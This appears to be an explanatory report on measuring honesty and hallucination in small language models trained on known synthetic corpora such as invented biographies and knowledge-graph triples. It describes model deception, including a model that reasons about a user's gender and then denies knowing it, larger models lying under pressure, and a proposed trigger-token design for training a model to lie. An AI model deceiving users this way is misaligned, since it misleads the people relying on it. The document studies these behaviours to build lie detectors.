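# Testing honesty in small language models whose whole training corpus is known

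## Why a wrong answer is hard to label as a lie, and what a known corpus changes

Researchers who study honesty in language models test whether a model's statements match what the model itself treats as true. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make a fair number of false statements. Many are plain errors, and some may be lies. Developers would like a detector that tells the two apart, but usually nobody can say with confidence which is which. Researchers can reduce this problem by training a small model on a controlled corpus, which is text generated by a known program or from a known table of facts. They can then list every fact in the corpus and count how often each one appears.

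### How a model learns, and where to look inside it

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text in a stack of layers, where each position can use information from the positions before it. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the transformer computes a probability for every possible next token. It generates text by picking one of the likely tokens, adding it to the sequence and repeating.

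The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a large set of numbers that start out random. Training compares the model's probabilities at each position in the corpus with the token that actually comes next, and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. The loss at each position is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token. No step checks whether the text is true. If the corpus contained "Lyon is the capital of France", training would make that sentence more probable in the same way as it would "Paris is the capital of France".

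Developers of large models first train them to predict the next token in a vast body of ordinary text, a stage called pretraining, and then adjust them in further stages. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. A fine-tuned model keeps much of what it learned from the earlier text, while a model trained from scratch on a controlled corpus has no earlier text to draw on.

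As a model processes a sentence, each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, called activations. Unlike the parameters, activations change with the input. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from the activations. The simplest kind multiplies them by a set of weights and adds up the results, which measures how far the activations lie along one direction in activation space. If true and false statements separate along such a direction, researchers call it a truth direction. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained probes on 800 true and 800 false statements, using the activations at each statement's last token. They caution that such a probe may respond to a related property instead, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. A probe can also show only that information is present,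 not whether the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers use an intervention, in which they deliberately change the activations and check whether the output changes as they predicted.

### Accuracy and honesty

Accuracy depends on whether a statement matches the world, while honesty depends on whether the speaker believes it. A person who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia and says so is honest but wrong. If the same person says "Canberra" to mislead a friend, the statement is accurate but the person is dishonest.

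*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) is a large test built around this distinction. It scores honesty by comparing a model's statements with its beliefs, and accuracy by comparing its beliefs with the facts. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest under pressure (−0.60). A benchmark of factual knowledge therefore cannot substitute for a benchmark of honesty, although researchers have often used one that way.

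All of this assumes that a model has beliefs. Ren and colleagues leave aside whether models have beliefs in the human sense. They count an answer as a belief if the model gives it when nothing pushes it to deceive and its answers to related questions are consistent with it. For example, a model that believes Paris is the capital of France should also give directions to Paris when a traveller asks the way to the French capital.

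A lie, in the broad sense, is a statement that a model makes although it believes the opposite. Ren and colleagues also require that the model intend the receiver to accept the statement. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, leave out intention but require the statement to be false, so the remark about Canberra would not count as a lie under their definition. They give a clear example of a lie, using a model they trained to treat its user as female. When the user asks for a French sentence about a trip to the bakery, the model notes in its written reasoning that the user is female and uses feminine endings. When the user asks directly whether the model believes the user is male or female, its reasoning again contains the answer, along with a reminder to deny it, and it replies that it has no information about the user's gender.

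A model hallucinates when it presents a false answer as knowledge, which it can do without believing otherwise. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. A model cannot work out a birthday it has not learned, because birthdays follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues derive a rough lower bound from this: if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions.

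Three different dates in a row suggest that the model wasn't drawing on a stored date. A single wrong date would have been much weaker evidence of this, and it would look the same as a lie. In the French example, the lie is visible only because the model writes out its reasoning and Cooney and colleagues trained it to reason that way.

### Why a lie detector needs cases with a known belief

To test a lie detector, an experimenter runs it on statements already labeled "lie" or "honest" and counts how often it agrees with the labels. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the field lacks examples that anyone can label with enough confidence. Bad labels can favor the worse detector. Suppose a test set holds 100 honest, true statements and 100 false ones labeled as lies, but 50 of the false ones are sincere mistakes. A perfect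 lie detector would flag only the 50 real lies and appear to miss the rest, while a detector that flagged every false statement would get a perfect score.

Training a model to make false statements does not establish that those statements are lies. Cooney and colleagues give the example of a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green. The model may still treat the sky as blue, in which case it is lying, but it may instead have come to treat the sky as green, or have learned to link the question to that answer without any belief involved. The researchers found little evidence of the beliefs that lying requires in most of the existing test models they surveyed. They also point out that building test sets is circular, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it states already means detecting a lie. Test sets can therefore contain only lies that are detectable in some other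 way.

With ordinary pretrained models, the usual workaround is to ask the same question twice. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) describes a typical version. The experimenters ask the model a science question with no further context and take the answer as its true belief. They then repeat the question with a made-up biography of an expert user who prefers a different answer, and if the model switches to that answer, they count it as a lie. This separates ignorance from dishonesty better than counting errors does, but it assumes that the model's belief stays the same from one prompt to the next. Smith and colleagues doubt that this always holds, even apart from the problem of role-play. When they told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to bring Gemini back to its own identity, and they concluded that the prompt had probably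 changed what the model believed.

Different measures of belief can also give conflicting results. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter model on false answers. The model then wrote false answers to open questions but still gave the true options more probability in multiple-choice questions. The more wrong the training answers were, the less well a truth probe separated true from false answers. Anyone who writes that a model "believes" something should therefore say which test they used.

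These difficulties come from the training text. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) note that developers rarely disclose in full the text their models are trained on, and that even a published corpus is too large for anyone to estimate how often a given fact occurs in it. To get around this, they fine-tune existing models on invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease. The training text about the cure is then known, but the model also retains everything else it learned in earlier training.

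### Three explanations of a wrong answer, and how lookup narrows them

*Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (Hron, Culp and colleagues, 2024) lists three possible reasons for a model's wrong answer when its training text is unknown. The text may never have contained the fact, the model may have failed to learn it, or the text may have contained a false version that the model learned. None of these is a lie, so calling an answer a lie requires ruling out all three.

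Tilda Voss Amari is an invented person whose row in a fact table gives Trieste as her birthplace. A program writes five short biographies of her, each giving that birthplace in a different sentence. A small model trains on these and on the biographies of many other invented people. A researcher then asks where Amari was born, and the model answers "Porto".

The researcher searches the corpus and finds five sentences that link Amari to Trieste, so the fact was in the training data. A second search finds no sentence that links her to Porto, so the model did not copy a false version. Both searches are conclusive because the program wrote every sentence from a known pattern. The same searches would prove little on web text. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) observe in *Physics of Language Models* that someone trying to filter out every sentence about Abraham Lincoln's birthplace could still miss a paraphrase,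 a French version or a garbled one.

The researcher can also create the other cases on purpose. If the program leaves Amari out, any city the model names is a guess. If it writes the false city, "Porto", in two of the five biographies, a model that merely reproduced the frequencies in its text would answer "Porto" 40% of the time. To show that the model prefers the truth, the researcher would need to find that it answers "Porto" less than 40% of the time.

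Even when the corpus is known, a model may infer a fact that no sentence in it states. Hron and colleagues give the example of a person's age, which follows from the date of birth. They therefore kept all the facts about each subject together when they split their data into seen and unseen parts. Other designs avoid the issue by drawing each fact independently, so that no fact implies another.

Finding the five sentences about Trieste in the corpus proves that the model was exposed to the birthplace, but only tests on the model can show whether it learned it. If the model completes one of the original sentences correctly, it has at least stored the fact. If it also answers new questions about the birthplace, in wordings it never met, it can use the fact. If such a model still answers "Porto" in some particular setting, all three of the explanations that Hron and colleagues list look weak,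 and a lie becomes a serious candidate, though a learned reflex or an unlucky random draw could produce the same word.

### The common recipe

Many experiments with controlled corpora, on varied subjects, follow the pattern that Allen-Zhu and Li set with their biographies. They created a table of 100,000 invented people, each with a unique name and attributes such as birth date, birth city, university and employer. A program drew most of the attributes at random and turned each row into six sentences, choosing every sentence from about 50 templates. They trained a transformer from scratch on the biographies alone. It had 124 million parameters, compared with about 600 billion in DeepSeek-V3.

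Other tests use material that the researchers held back. Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned their model on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on the other half. The model had been trained on biographies of the second group but not on questions about them, so a correct answer had to come from the biographies. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, held back wordings instead. They reserved some of the templates for each person for evaluation, so a model could not succeed by reciting a memorised sentence. Researchers can also hold back whole people, which gives them questions whose answers the model cannot have learned.

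Zucchet and colleagues also calculated the lowest loss a model could reach if it had learned how common each attribute value is but nothing about any individual. This loss equals the entropy of the distribution of values. In Allen-Zhu and Li's table, where 67,200 birth dates are equally likely, it is about 16 bits per date, and a model with a lower loss must have learned something about particular people. This baseline can't be calculated exactly for web text, because nobody knows the true distribution. Finally, researchers train probes on the activations to find out where the model holds a fact, for instance whether the birth city can already be decoded from the activations at the person's name.

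Few of these experiments were designed to study lying. Allen-Zhu and Li studied how a model stores and retrieves knowledge, and Hron and colleagues studied how hallucination changes with model size. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) uses transformers with as few as 8,767 parameters, trained on random strings, to examine why a model with limited memory must accept some non-facts as facts. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) comes closer, with a corpus of arithmetic by truthful and untruthful agents, but it examines how the mixture of sources affects the truthfulness of the model's own answers. Applying this work to honesty is therefore partly an inference. That inference is well founded for ruling out ignorance and bad sources as causes of a false answer, but much less secure for lying itself, because a model that completes biographies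 or equations usually has nobody to mislead and nothing to gain from a false answer.

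## Synthetic biographies: a fact in the corpus is not yet a fact the model can use

When a chatbot gives Abraham Lincoln's birthplace correctly, it may be drawing on a biography in its training text, or that text may have included the same question with its answer. Allen-Zhu and Li built their invented population to separate these two cases. They found that a model can recite a biography almost without error and still get nearly every question about the person wrong, which matters for honesty tests too.

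### A population of 100,000 invented people

The program picks each person's full name from 160 million combinations. It then picks a birth date (67,200 options), a birth city (200), a university (300), a major (100) and an employer (263), each independently of the others. The sixth attribute, the city where the person works, is the location of the employer's headquarters.

In the plainest version of the corpus, every person gets one biography. Its six sentences always come in the same order, and the full name appears only in the first. Tilda Voss Amari, the invented woman from Trieste, might get this one:

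> Tilda Voss Amari was born on March 9, 1981. She was born in Trieste. She earned her degree at Leiden University. She studied hydrology there. She later joined Corvane Shipping. She moved to Rotterdam for the job.

Other versions give her several biographies written from newly drawn templates, shuffle the sentences, or repeat her full name in each one. Every version contains the same true facts about her, so the design does not test how a model handles conflicting biographies.

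### Near-perfect recitation, 9.7% correct answers

Allen-Zhu and Li first trained a model on the biographies alone, going through them 540 times. By the end it predicted the first token of each attribute correctly more than 99% of the time, so it had stored the facts. They then fine-tuned it on six questions about each person in half the group and tested it on questions about the other half, counting only exact matches as correct.

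| Biographies in the training text | Correct answers about the test half |
|---|---|
| One per person, fixed sentence order | 9.7% |
| One per person, sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| Five per person, reworded, fixed order | 41% |
| Five per person, same wording, shuffled | 70% |
| Five per person, reworded and shuffled | 96.6% |

Shuffling the sentences five times helped more than rewording them five times, and doing both made nearly every fact usable. A bigger model, with 682 million parameters, failed in the same way even after 1,350 training passes over the single biographies.

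Forgetting the biographies during fine-tuning on questions cannot be the main cause of the low test accuracy. Allen-Zhu and Li checked this by freezing the original parameters and training only small additions to them, which leaves most of the earlier learning in place. Test accuracy rose only slightly.

Two other changes helped the model answer questions about people with only one biography each, without rewriting those biographies. When the researchers mixed the questions about half the people into the training text from the start, the model answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half. In another test, they added 100,000 "celebrities", new people with five reworded, shuffled biographies each, and fine-tuned the model on questions about the celebrities only. Accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their biographies had not changed. Adding ordinary English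 text instead of celebrities did not have this effect.

The celebrity result is a problem for trying to establish what a model knows by searching its corpus. Whether the model could use a fact from the same sentence about the same person depended on what the rest of the corpus said about other people.

### Where the model keeps the fact

The fixed sentence order may explain this. By the time the model has to predict Amari's employer, it has already read her name, birth date, birthplace, university and major. That combination identifies her as well as her name does. Training only lowers the loss on the next token, and linking "Corvane Shipping" to all the preceding text lowers it as much as linking it to her name alone. But a question about her employer contains only her name.

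To find out where the information was stored, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes to predict each of the six attributes in a biography from the last layer's activations at the word just before each attribute. In the model trained on one biography per person, a probe for the employer was right about 2% of the time until the word immediately before the employer, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. In the model trained on five reworded, shuffled biographies per person, probes predicted all six attributes almost perfectly from the earliest position. Because the order kept changing, only the name reliably came before the employer, and the model had learned to link the employer to the name.

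A second set of probes read the activations after a text containing only the person's name. Across versions of the corpus, the accuracy of these probes closely followed the accuracy of the answers. The results for birth dates also fit the explanation. The birth date always came straight after the name, and the model trained on single biographies got 33% of birth dates right but did badly on the other attributes.

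This evidence is correlational, since nobody moved a fact from one place to another inside the model to see whether the answers changed. But the probe results match the model's answers across many versions of the corpus, which is stronger evidence than most probing studies have.

Allen-Zhu and Li's conclusion that fine-tuning may never repair a badly stored fact looks too pessimistic for pretrained models. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a pretrained model with 1.5 billion parameters, on invented facts written as just a person's name, a meaningless token, and the name of, say, the person's mother. After 20 passes, the model correctly answered only 36% of questions about these facts in ordinary wordings. One more pass over 50 of the facts, each paired with a natural question, raised accuracy on the other facts to 76%.

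Qwen had already been trained on a lot of text about mothers and authors, unlike a model trained from scratch on biographies. The drill also put each answer right after the name, as the biographies did with the birth date. That may have tied the answer to the name from the start. If so, the same mechanism explains both studies' results, and the studies differ only in how the training text was laid out.

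### Usable for which question?

Answering "What did Amari study?" is about the easiest use of a fact. In a companion study, Allen-Zhu and Li took models trained on five reworded, shuffled biographies of each person. When asked directly, these models gave almost every birth date and 98% of majors correctly. Allen-Zhu and Li then fine-tuned them on questions that require one step beyond recalling the fact.

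One question was whether a person was born in an even-numbered month. Answering it only requires sorting twelve months into two groups, but after training on 10,000 people, the model answered correctly for just 76% of other people, where guessing gives 50%. With 50,000 people it reached 95%. The model did worse when it had to compare two people. The researchers gave each of the 100 majors an arbitrary "luckiness" score and asked which person had the luckier major. After training on 50,000 people, the model scored 53.9%, against a baseline of 50.5%. In a larger experiment, training on 2.5 million examples barely raised accuracy above chance.

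Accuracy on the luckiness comparison rose to 99.6% when the model wrote down the two majors before answering. Writing them down during training did not help if the model then had to answer directly (55%). Some models could give a full birth date correctly but not the year alone. The American format puts the year last, and these models could produce it only after the month and day.

The models scored near zero when given all of a person's attributes and asked only for the first name, a reverse lookup. Changing the training method or the number of rewordings did not help. The score improved only when the biographies put attributes before the name. Large pretrained models have shown the same weakness.

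These results complicate the consistency test that Ren and colleagues use for belief. Suppose a small model says that Amari studied hydrology but makes a mistake when comparing her major with someone else's. The mistake doesn't show that the model doubts its first answer, because it fails the same comparison for everyone. A related question is informative only if the model can answer it about people when there is no pressure to lie, or if the experimenter lets it write out the intermediate step.

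### How much fits into a small model

A model may also lack a fact because it is too small to store it. In a 2024 study, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters on synthetic biographies of up to 10 million people and measured in bits how much each model had learned. Identifying one of *K* equally likely items takes log₂ *K* bits. When every fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored about 2 bits per parameter and none exceeded 2.3. When every fact appeared 100 times, the peak fell to about 1 bit per parameter.

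This makes it possible to work out how large a model a given population needs. Take 50,000 people. Each person's attributes contain:

- pronoun, one of 2: 1 bit
- birth date, one of 67,200: 16.04 bits
- birth city, one of 200: 7.64 bits
- university, one of 300: 8.23 bits
- major, one of 100: 6.64 bits
- employer, one of 263: 8.04 bits

That comes to 47.6 bits per person. The city of work adds nothing, because the employer determines it. The model must also learn which of the 160 million possible names belong to the population, which takes roughly log₂(160,000,000 / 50,000) = 11.6 bits per person. The total is 59.2 bits per person, or 2.96 million bits for all 50,000 people.

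Allen-Zhu and Li found that models learn a population almost perfectly if it contains no more than 1.8 bits of information per model parameter. The population here contains 2.96 million bits, so it needs about 1.65 million parameters. The biographies average 73 tokens, so presenting each person 1,000 times takes about 3.65 billion tokens. An experimenter who can present each person only 100 times should plan for at least 3 million parameters.

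For the original 100,000 people, the same calculation gives 3.2 million parameters. The model that answered 9.7% of the questions correctly had 88 million, not counting those for tokens that never occur in the biographies. That is about 27 times as many as it needed, so lack of capacity doesn't explain its failure.

Estimates of capacity vary with the training material. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter in *How much do language models memorize?*, using uniformly random data, which gives a model nothing to generalize from. At that rate, 820,000 parameters would be enough to store the facts about the 50,000 people. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats 2 to 4 bits per parameter as the plausible range. For an honesty experiment, it is sensible to choose a model several times larger than any of these estimates requires. This rules out lack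 of capacity, so the exact value hardly matters.

Two findings show why a capacity calculation cannot replace a test. When each person had a single biography that never changed, models still stored nearly 2 bits per parameter, but they could use almost none of that knowledge to answer questions. Filler text can also reduce how much a model stores about everyone else. Allen-Zhu and Li made seven eighths of the training text out of biographies of people who appeared too rarely for the model to learn them. The model then stored only a twentieth as much about the remaining people as it had without the filler, although it saw each of their facts 100 times. Putting a special token in front of every useful biography reduced the loss to a factor of two.

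### When the facts arrive during training

Zucchet and colleagues tracked this kind of learning throughout training. Fine-tuning a model on questions at every checkpoint would have taken far too much compute, so they redesigned the biographies to make recall measurable from the loss. Every sentence names the person and the type of attribute before it gives the value. After "Tilda Voss Amari is a native of", a model that has learned her birthplace can predict "Trieste". The model had 44 million parameters, and the population was 64,000 people. For each person, the researchers separately chose 5 of the 25 templates per attribute to keep for evaluation.

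They compared this loss with the entropy baseline, the best score open to a model that knows no individuals. For an attribute whose values occur with frequencies *p*₁, …, *p*ₖ, the baseline is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

A model reaches this loss by predicting exactly these frequencies, and any other prediction that ignores the person gives a higher loss. If all *K* values are equally likely, *H* is log₂ *K*. Averaged over the six attributes in this population, the "no knowledge" baseline is about 9.8 bits, equivalent to a uniform guess among nearly 900 values.

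Training went through three phases. First, the model quickly learned how common each value was, and its loss reached the baseline. The loss then stayed on a plateau, whose length grew almost in proportion to the number of people. Finally, the loss fell further as the model began to connect individuals with their attributes. A copy of the model taken from the plateau would produce well-formed biographies with plausible cities and employers, but it would not have learned any individual's attributes.

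During the plateau, the model came to attend more to the name when predicting a value. Attention is the part of a transformer that determines which earlier tokens each position draws on. To test whether too little attention to the name was delaying learning, Zucchet and colleagues trained a new model from the same starting point but replaced its attention patterns throughout with those of a model that had already passed the plateau. The new model had no plateau. Until attention links the value to the name, training on an error in predicting the value mostly adjusts the wrong connections.

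A loss above the baseline is also a sign of false confidence. A model that has seen nothing about a person should predict from the overall frequencies, which would give it exactly the baseline loss. If it instead puts 90% of its probability on one of the 100 majors, chosen at random, and spreads the rest evenly, its average loss is about 9.9 bits, compared with 6.6 for an even spread over all 100. Zucchet and colleagues tested their model on 16,000 people who were absent from the corpus and found that its loss on them rose above the baseline shortly after the plateau, when it began to learn about the people who were in the corpus.

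On average, the model was less confident about people who weren't in its training corpus than about people who were, so confidence can help detect false answers. But the model also gave confident answers about people who weren't in the corpus, so a confident answer from such a model is only weak evidence of a belief.

### How fine-tuning damages stored facts

Most honesty experiments fine-tune the model at some point, either to teach it a question format or to make it lie. Zucchet and colleagues measured how this can affect facts the model has already learned by continuing to train their model on biographies of new people only. Accuracy on the original 64,000 people collapsed within about a hundred steps, when the model had learned hardly anything about the new ones. The original training had taken 16,000 steps. Adding more new people made the collapse worse. Mixing old biographies back in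 reduced the final loss of accuracy but did not prevent the initial drop.

In another run, fine-tuning on people the model had already seen caused no sudden fall in accuracy. The population contained 8,000 people who appeared often and 120,000 who appeared rarely, and the model had learned about half of the facts about the rare ones. Fine-tuning on those same people raised its accuracy from around 50% to nearly 70%.

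Zucchet and colleagues put the damage down to changes in the feed-forward layers, which act as a lookup table from names to attributes. Attention patterns stayed stable, and a tiny network with no attention behaved in much the same way. They described much of the knowledge as erased. More recent work, with Zucchet among its authors, shows that accuracy can collapse without the knowledge being erased.

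Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, split the possible values of each attribute into two lists. People in group A had only values from the first list, and people in group B had only values from the second. After the model had learned both groups, the researchers fine-tuned it on new people with values from the second list. Recall of group A collapsed, then partly recovered as the model learned the new people, although no biography from group A had reappeared. Recall of group A then went into a slow, lasting decline.

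The explanation starts from what all the questions have in common. Prompts about hometowns look alike, so their activations share a component. Every new person pushes the model toward the second list of cities, and through the shared component this push moves the predictions for everybody. To isolate it, Palit and colleagues wrote the change in the model's scores for an old fact *a* after *t* steps as

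*z*ₐ(*t*) − *z*ₐ(0) = *c*(*t*) + *v*ₐ(*t*),

where *c*(*t*) is the average change over all group A facts about the same attribute and *v*ₐ(*t*) is what is particular to this fact. Subtracting *c*(*t*) removed the collapse entirely, and only the slow decline remained. If Amari belonged to group A, the model would have stopped answering "Trieste" because every city on the second list had overtaken it, with her own record more or less intact.

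The recovery comes from normalization, which rescales the activations to a fixed size. If the shared component is large, the part that distinguishes one person from another must be smaller. Once the model has learned the new people individually, the distinguishing part has to be larger, so further training shrinks the shared component again.

It is unclear whether the collapse that Zucchet and colleagues saw was recoverable in this way. Their program drew the new people's attributes from the same lists as the old people's, and under that condition Palit and colleagues found a slow decline with no collapse. Outside toy settings, fine-tuning OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained model, on invented people with random attributes produced the same fall and partial recovery in recall of real facts. Fine-tuning it on real products and their makers produced a fall with no recovery, though removing a single direction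 from each weight update brought most of the old facts back. These results come from one model, and Palit and colleagues expect recovery to be weaker on real data.

Fine-tuning a pretrained model on new facts can make it less accurate on facts it already knew, and training only on known facts can limit this harm. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, sorted questions by whether a model with 1.5 billion parameters always or never answered them correctly, then fine-tuned it on 8,000 of each kind. Its accuracy on other facts it had known peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. When the training questions covered only known facts, accuracy held at 96%.

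The harm depended on how much the new material resembled the old. Invented names that looked like real ones caused more forgetting as their number grew, while random identifiers caused almost none, even with a million new facts. Kaplan and colleagues reduced the forgetting to about 2 points by penalizing the model for drifting from its earlier output probabilities. Training only the attention layers also protected the old facts. The model still learned the question format that way, but only 1% of the new facts.

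### What an honesty test has to measure

Even the best-trained biography model needs checking fact by fact. At 96.6% accuracy, it makes about 34 honest mistakes in 1,000 questions. If it also lies on 50 questions it could have answered correctly, about 40% of its 84 false answers are mistakes rather than lies. To guard against this, a tester can ask for Amari's birthplace beforehand in several wordings the model has not seen, and keep the question only if the model always answers Trieste. Cooney and colleagues apply a similar filter to models they prompt to lie, keeping only the questions that a model answers correctly under a neutral prompt.

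That filter is enough when the lie comes from a prompt, because the parameters stay the same. Training a model to lie changes them. None of the biography experiments trained a model to lie, so we don't know how much this would damage the stored facts, but there is reason to expect a lot. Kaplan and colleagues found that forgetting grows with the overlap between new and stored facts, and a false birthplace for Amari overlaps with the true one about as much as two facts can. If all the false answers come from a narrow set of cities, the shared shift that Palit and colleagues describe could also hide true birthplaces that the training never targeted.

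The experimenter therefore has to measure the knowledge again after the training. This is harder than before because, as Smith and colleagues point out, a model that has learned to conceal a belief may no longer show it in its answers. They suggest using beliefs that also affect other behavior, which the experimenter can observe without asking about the belief directly. With biographies, an experimenter could train the model to lie only when a certain token appears, then test it on the same people without the token, in wordings the lie training never used. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned for just as long on true answers, would show how much knowledge is lost through fine-tuning alone.

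Suppose the lie-trained model no longer says "Trieste" under any wording, but subtracting the shared shift brings the answer back. Training had not erased the fact from the parameters. But the model could not retrieve it when it answered "Porto", and recovering the fact afterwards does not make that answer a lie.

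## A knowledge graph as the whole corpus: measuring false answers and detecting them

Hron and colleagues trained models on a list of bare facts, all in the same fixed form, whereas the biographies could state one fact in dozens of wordings. They counted how often the models got those facts wrong, then trained detectors to catch the wrong answers. Their main finding about the detectors was that larger models' errors are harder to detect, but the measure they used cannot support this.

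### Facts without sentences

A knowledge graph stores each fact as a triple made up of a subject, a predicate that names the relation, and an object. Amari's birthplace would become "Tilda Voss Amari, place of birth, Trieste". Hron and colleagues took their triples from Google's Knowledge Graph, so the facts concern real people, albums and scientific papers. They put a marker before each of the three parts and joined them into one string, about 13 tokens long on average. They then trained transformers from scratch on these strings. The models ranged from 3.15 million to 1.61 billion parameters, not counting those that encode the tokens.

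The researchers tested a model by giving it a subject and a predicate and letting it complete the object. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it matched none of the objects that the graph lists for that pair. Some pairs have several right answers, such as the tracks on an album, and the researchers dropped any pair with more than 20. Because they compared answers only with the graph, a real track missing from it would count as a hallucination. A corpus about invented people avoids this problem because nothing is true of them outside the fact table.

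A model trained on triples doesn't have to learn grammar or match up paraphrases. But learning one fact does little to help it learn the next, and each fact appears only once per pass through the data.

The researchers divided the graph by subject into three sets:

- The fully visible set has 556 million triples. Language models trained on all of it or on samples, and detectors trained on samples of 1% or 10%.
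- The partially visible set has up to 1.6 million triples, which the language models trained on and the detectors did not.
- The invisible set has 19,311 triples that neither saw.

The partially visible set can be used to test a detector on facts that the language model has seen but the detector has not. The 1% sample, about 6.5 million triples, was small enough for training runs of up to 200 passes.

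### How often the models were wrong

On the 1% sample, the largest and longest-trained model still gave false answers about 5% of the time when asked about facts in its training text. This was at a temperature of 1.0, where the program draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. At a temperature of 0, where the program always takes the most probable token, the rate fell to about 1.5%. So roughly 70% of the false answers seem to come from random draws that produced a wrong object even though the model gave the right one a higher probability.

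For each subject and predicate, Hron and colleagues generated 16 answers and measured recall, the share of the listed objects that appeared at least once. Lower temperatures gave fewer false answers but also lower recall. At temperature 0, a model always generates its top answer, so for an album with ten tracks it gives the same answer 16 times and its recall is at most 10%.

The models needed 20 or more passes over the corpus to get near their lowest error rate on the facts in it, whereas developers of large models usually make only one pass or a few. The long training eventually made the models worse on facts they had not seen, especially at temperature 0. No model got below 50% false answers on unseen facts. For a given model size and number of passes, a larger sample of the graph raised the error rate because the model had more separate facts to memorize.

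Reducing the error rate to 5% required a model about ten times larger than the usual guidelines recommend for that amount of text. Limited capacity probably does not explain the remaining errors, since the largest model had about 250 parameters for every triple in the 1% sample. Allen-Zhu and Li measured a capacity of 1 bit per parameter for facts presented 100 times. Even at that rate, the model could store about 250 bits per triple, which should be plenty for a string of 13 tokens.

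### Why facts outside the corpus produce errors

The high error rate on unseen facts is unsurprising because many of them are as arbitrary as birthdays. The models also had no way to decline to answer, since their corpus contains only completed triples. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) derived a minimum error rate for such arbitrary facts.

The analysis starts with a corpus of *n* documents, all true and drawn independently from the same source. Each document states at most one fact. Some facts appear many times, some once and some never. The chance that the next document will state a fact not yet in the corpus can be estimated by dividing the number of facts that appear exactly once by *n*, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 2,000 facts appear exactly once in 10,000 documents, about 20% of further documents should state a new fact.

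Now take a model that is calibrated, meaning that the probabilities it gives to statements match how often such statements occur in real text. It has to keep about 20% of its probability for statements it has never seen. It cannot tell which of those are true, and for most kinds of fact the false ones are vastly more numerous. Nearly all of the 20% therefore goes to falsehoods. With at least 99% probability,

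*H* ≥ *M* − *C* − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*,

where *H* is the share of generated statements that are false, *M* is the share of facts seen exactly once, and *C* measures how far the model is from calibration. With 10,000 documents the last term alone is 7 percentage points, so the guaranteed minimum is at most 13%. This simple form also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true.

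The formula uses the once-seen facts only to estimate how much the corpus leaves out. A model could store all of them perfectly and the bound would still hold. The bound therefore helps explain the errors on unseen facts in Hron and colleagues' experiment, but not the 5% error rate on facts in the corpus. It also can't quantify the errors on unseen facts, because the graph lists each triple once by design, so the number of once-seen facts can't be used to estimate how many are missing.

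Kalai and Vempala's bound covers text that a model generates without a prompt. Kalai and colleagues later extended it to questions, with "I don't know" as a permitted answer. In their version, the share of questions that appear once with a real answer is again the starting point, and the deductions are

2/*E* + (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* + *δ*,

where *E* is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, *N* is the number of training examples and *δ* is a measure of miscalibration. A birthday has 364 wrong answers. If 20% of the examples are birthdays that occur once, a calibrated model trained on a million examples must be wrong at least 7.7% of the time. With 100 million examples the minimum is 18%, so the simple rule of "at least 20%" is a good approximation only for very large corpora.

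A model can avoid the bound by giving up calibration. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that looks up answers to a fixed set of questions and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but its probabilities don't match those of ordinary text.

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship by varying how often facts repeat. They first trained bigram models, which predict each token from only the previous one, on 10,000 film records listing an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0 to 100%, the rate of false records rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. They then fine-tuned four pretrained transformers, T5-Small, T5-Large, GPT2-Medium and GPT2-Large, on samples of invented biographies. These models also hallucinated less when fewer facts appeared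 only once.

This supports the direction of the effect, though Miao and Kearns used the inequality as a guide and did not check it term by term. They also didn't train any transformers from scratch, so they knew the whole training text only for the bigram models. The samples were all the same size, so samples with fewer once-seen facts also had fewer different facts to learn. Hron and colleagues' results suggest that having fewer different facts to learn would lower the error rate by itself.

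Late in the fine-tuning of T5-Small, Miao and Kearns also began repeating 5% of the biographies ten times to disturb the model's calibration. Hallucination fell by about 40% while calibration got worse, a trade-off that the bound allows. But in the two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, and only repetition at the start reduced it, by 8 to 10%.

*Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) returns to training from scratch on triples, using transformers of 0.66 to 18.4 million parameters. Its graph is built with rules, so a model can infer some facts it hasn't seen. Hron and colleagues had no list of such rules, so it is hard to tell how many of their models' correct answers on unseen triples came from inference rather than lucky guesses.

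### Four kinds of detector

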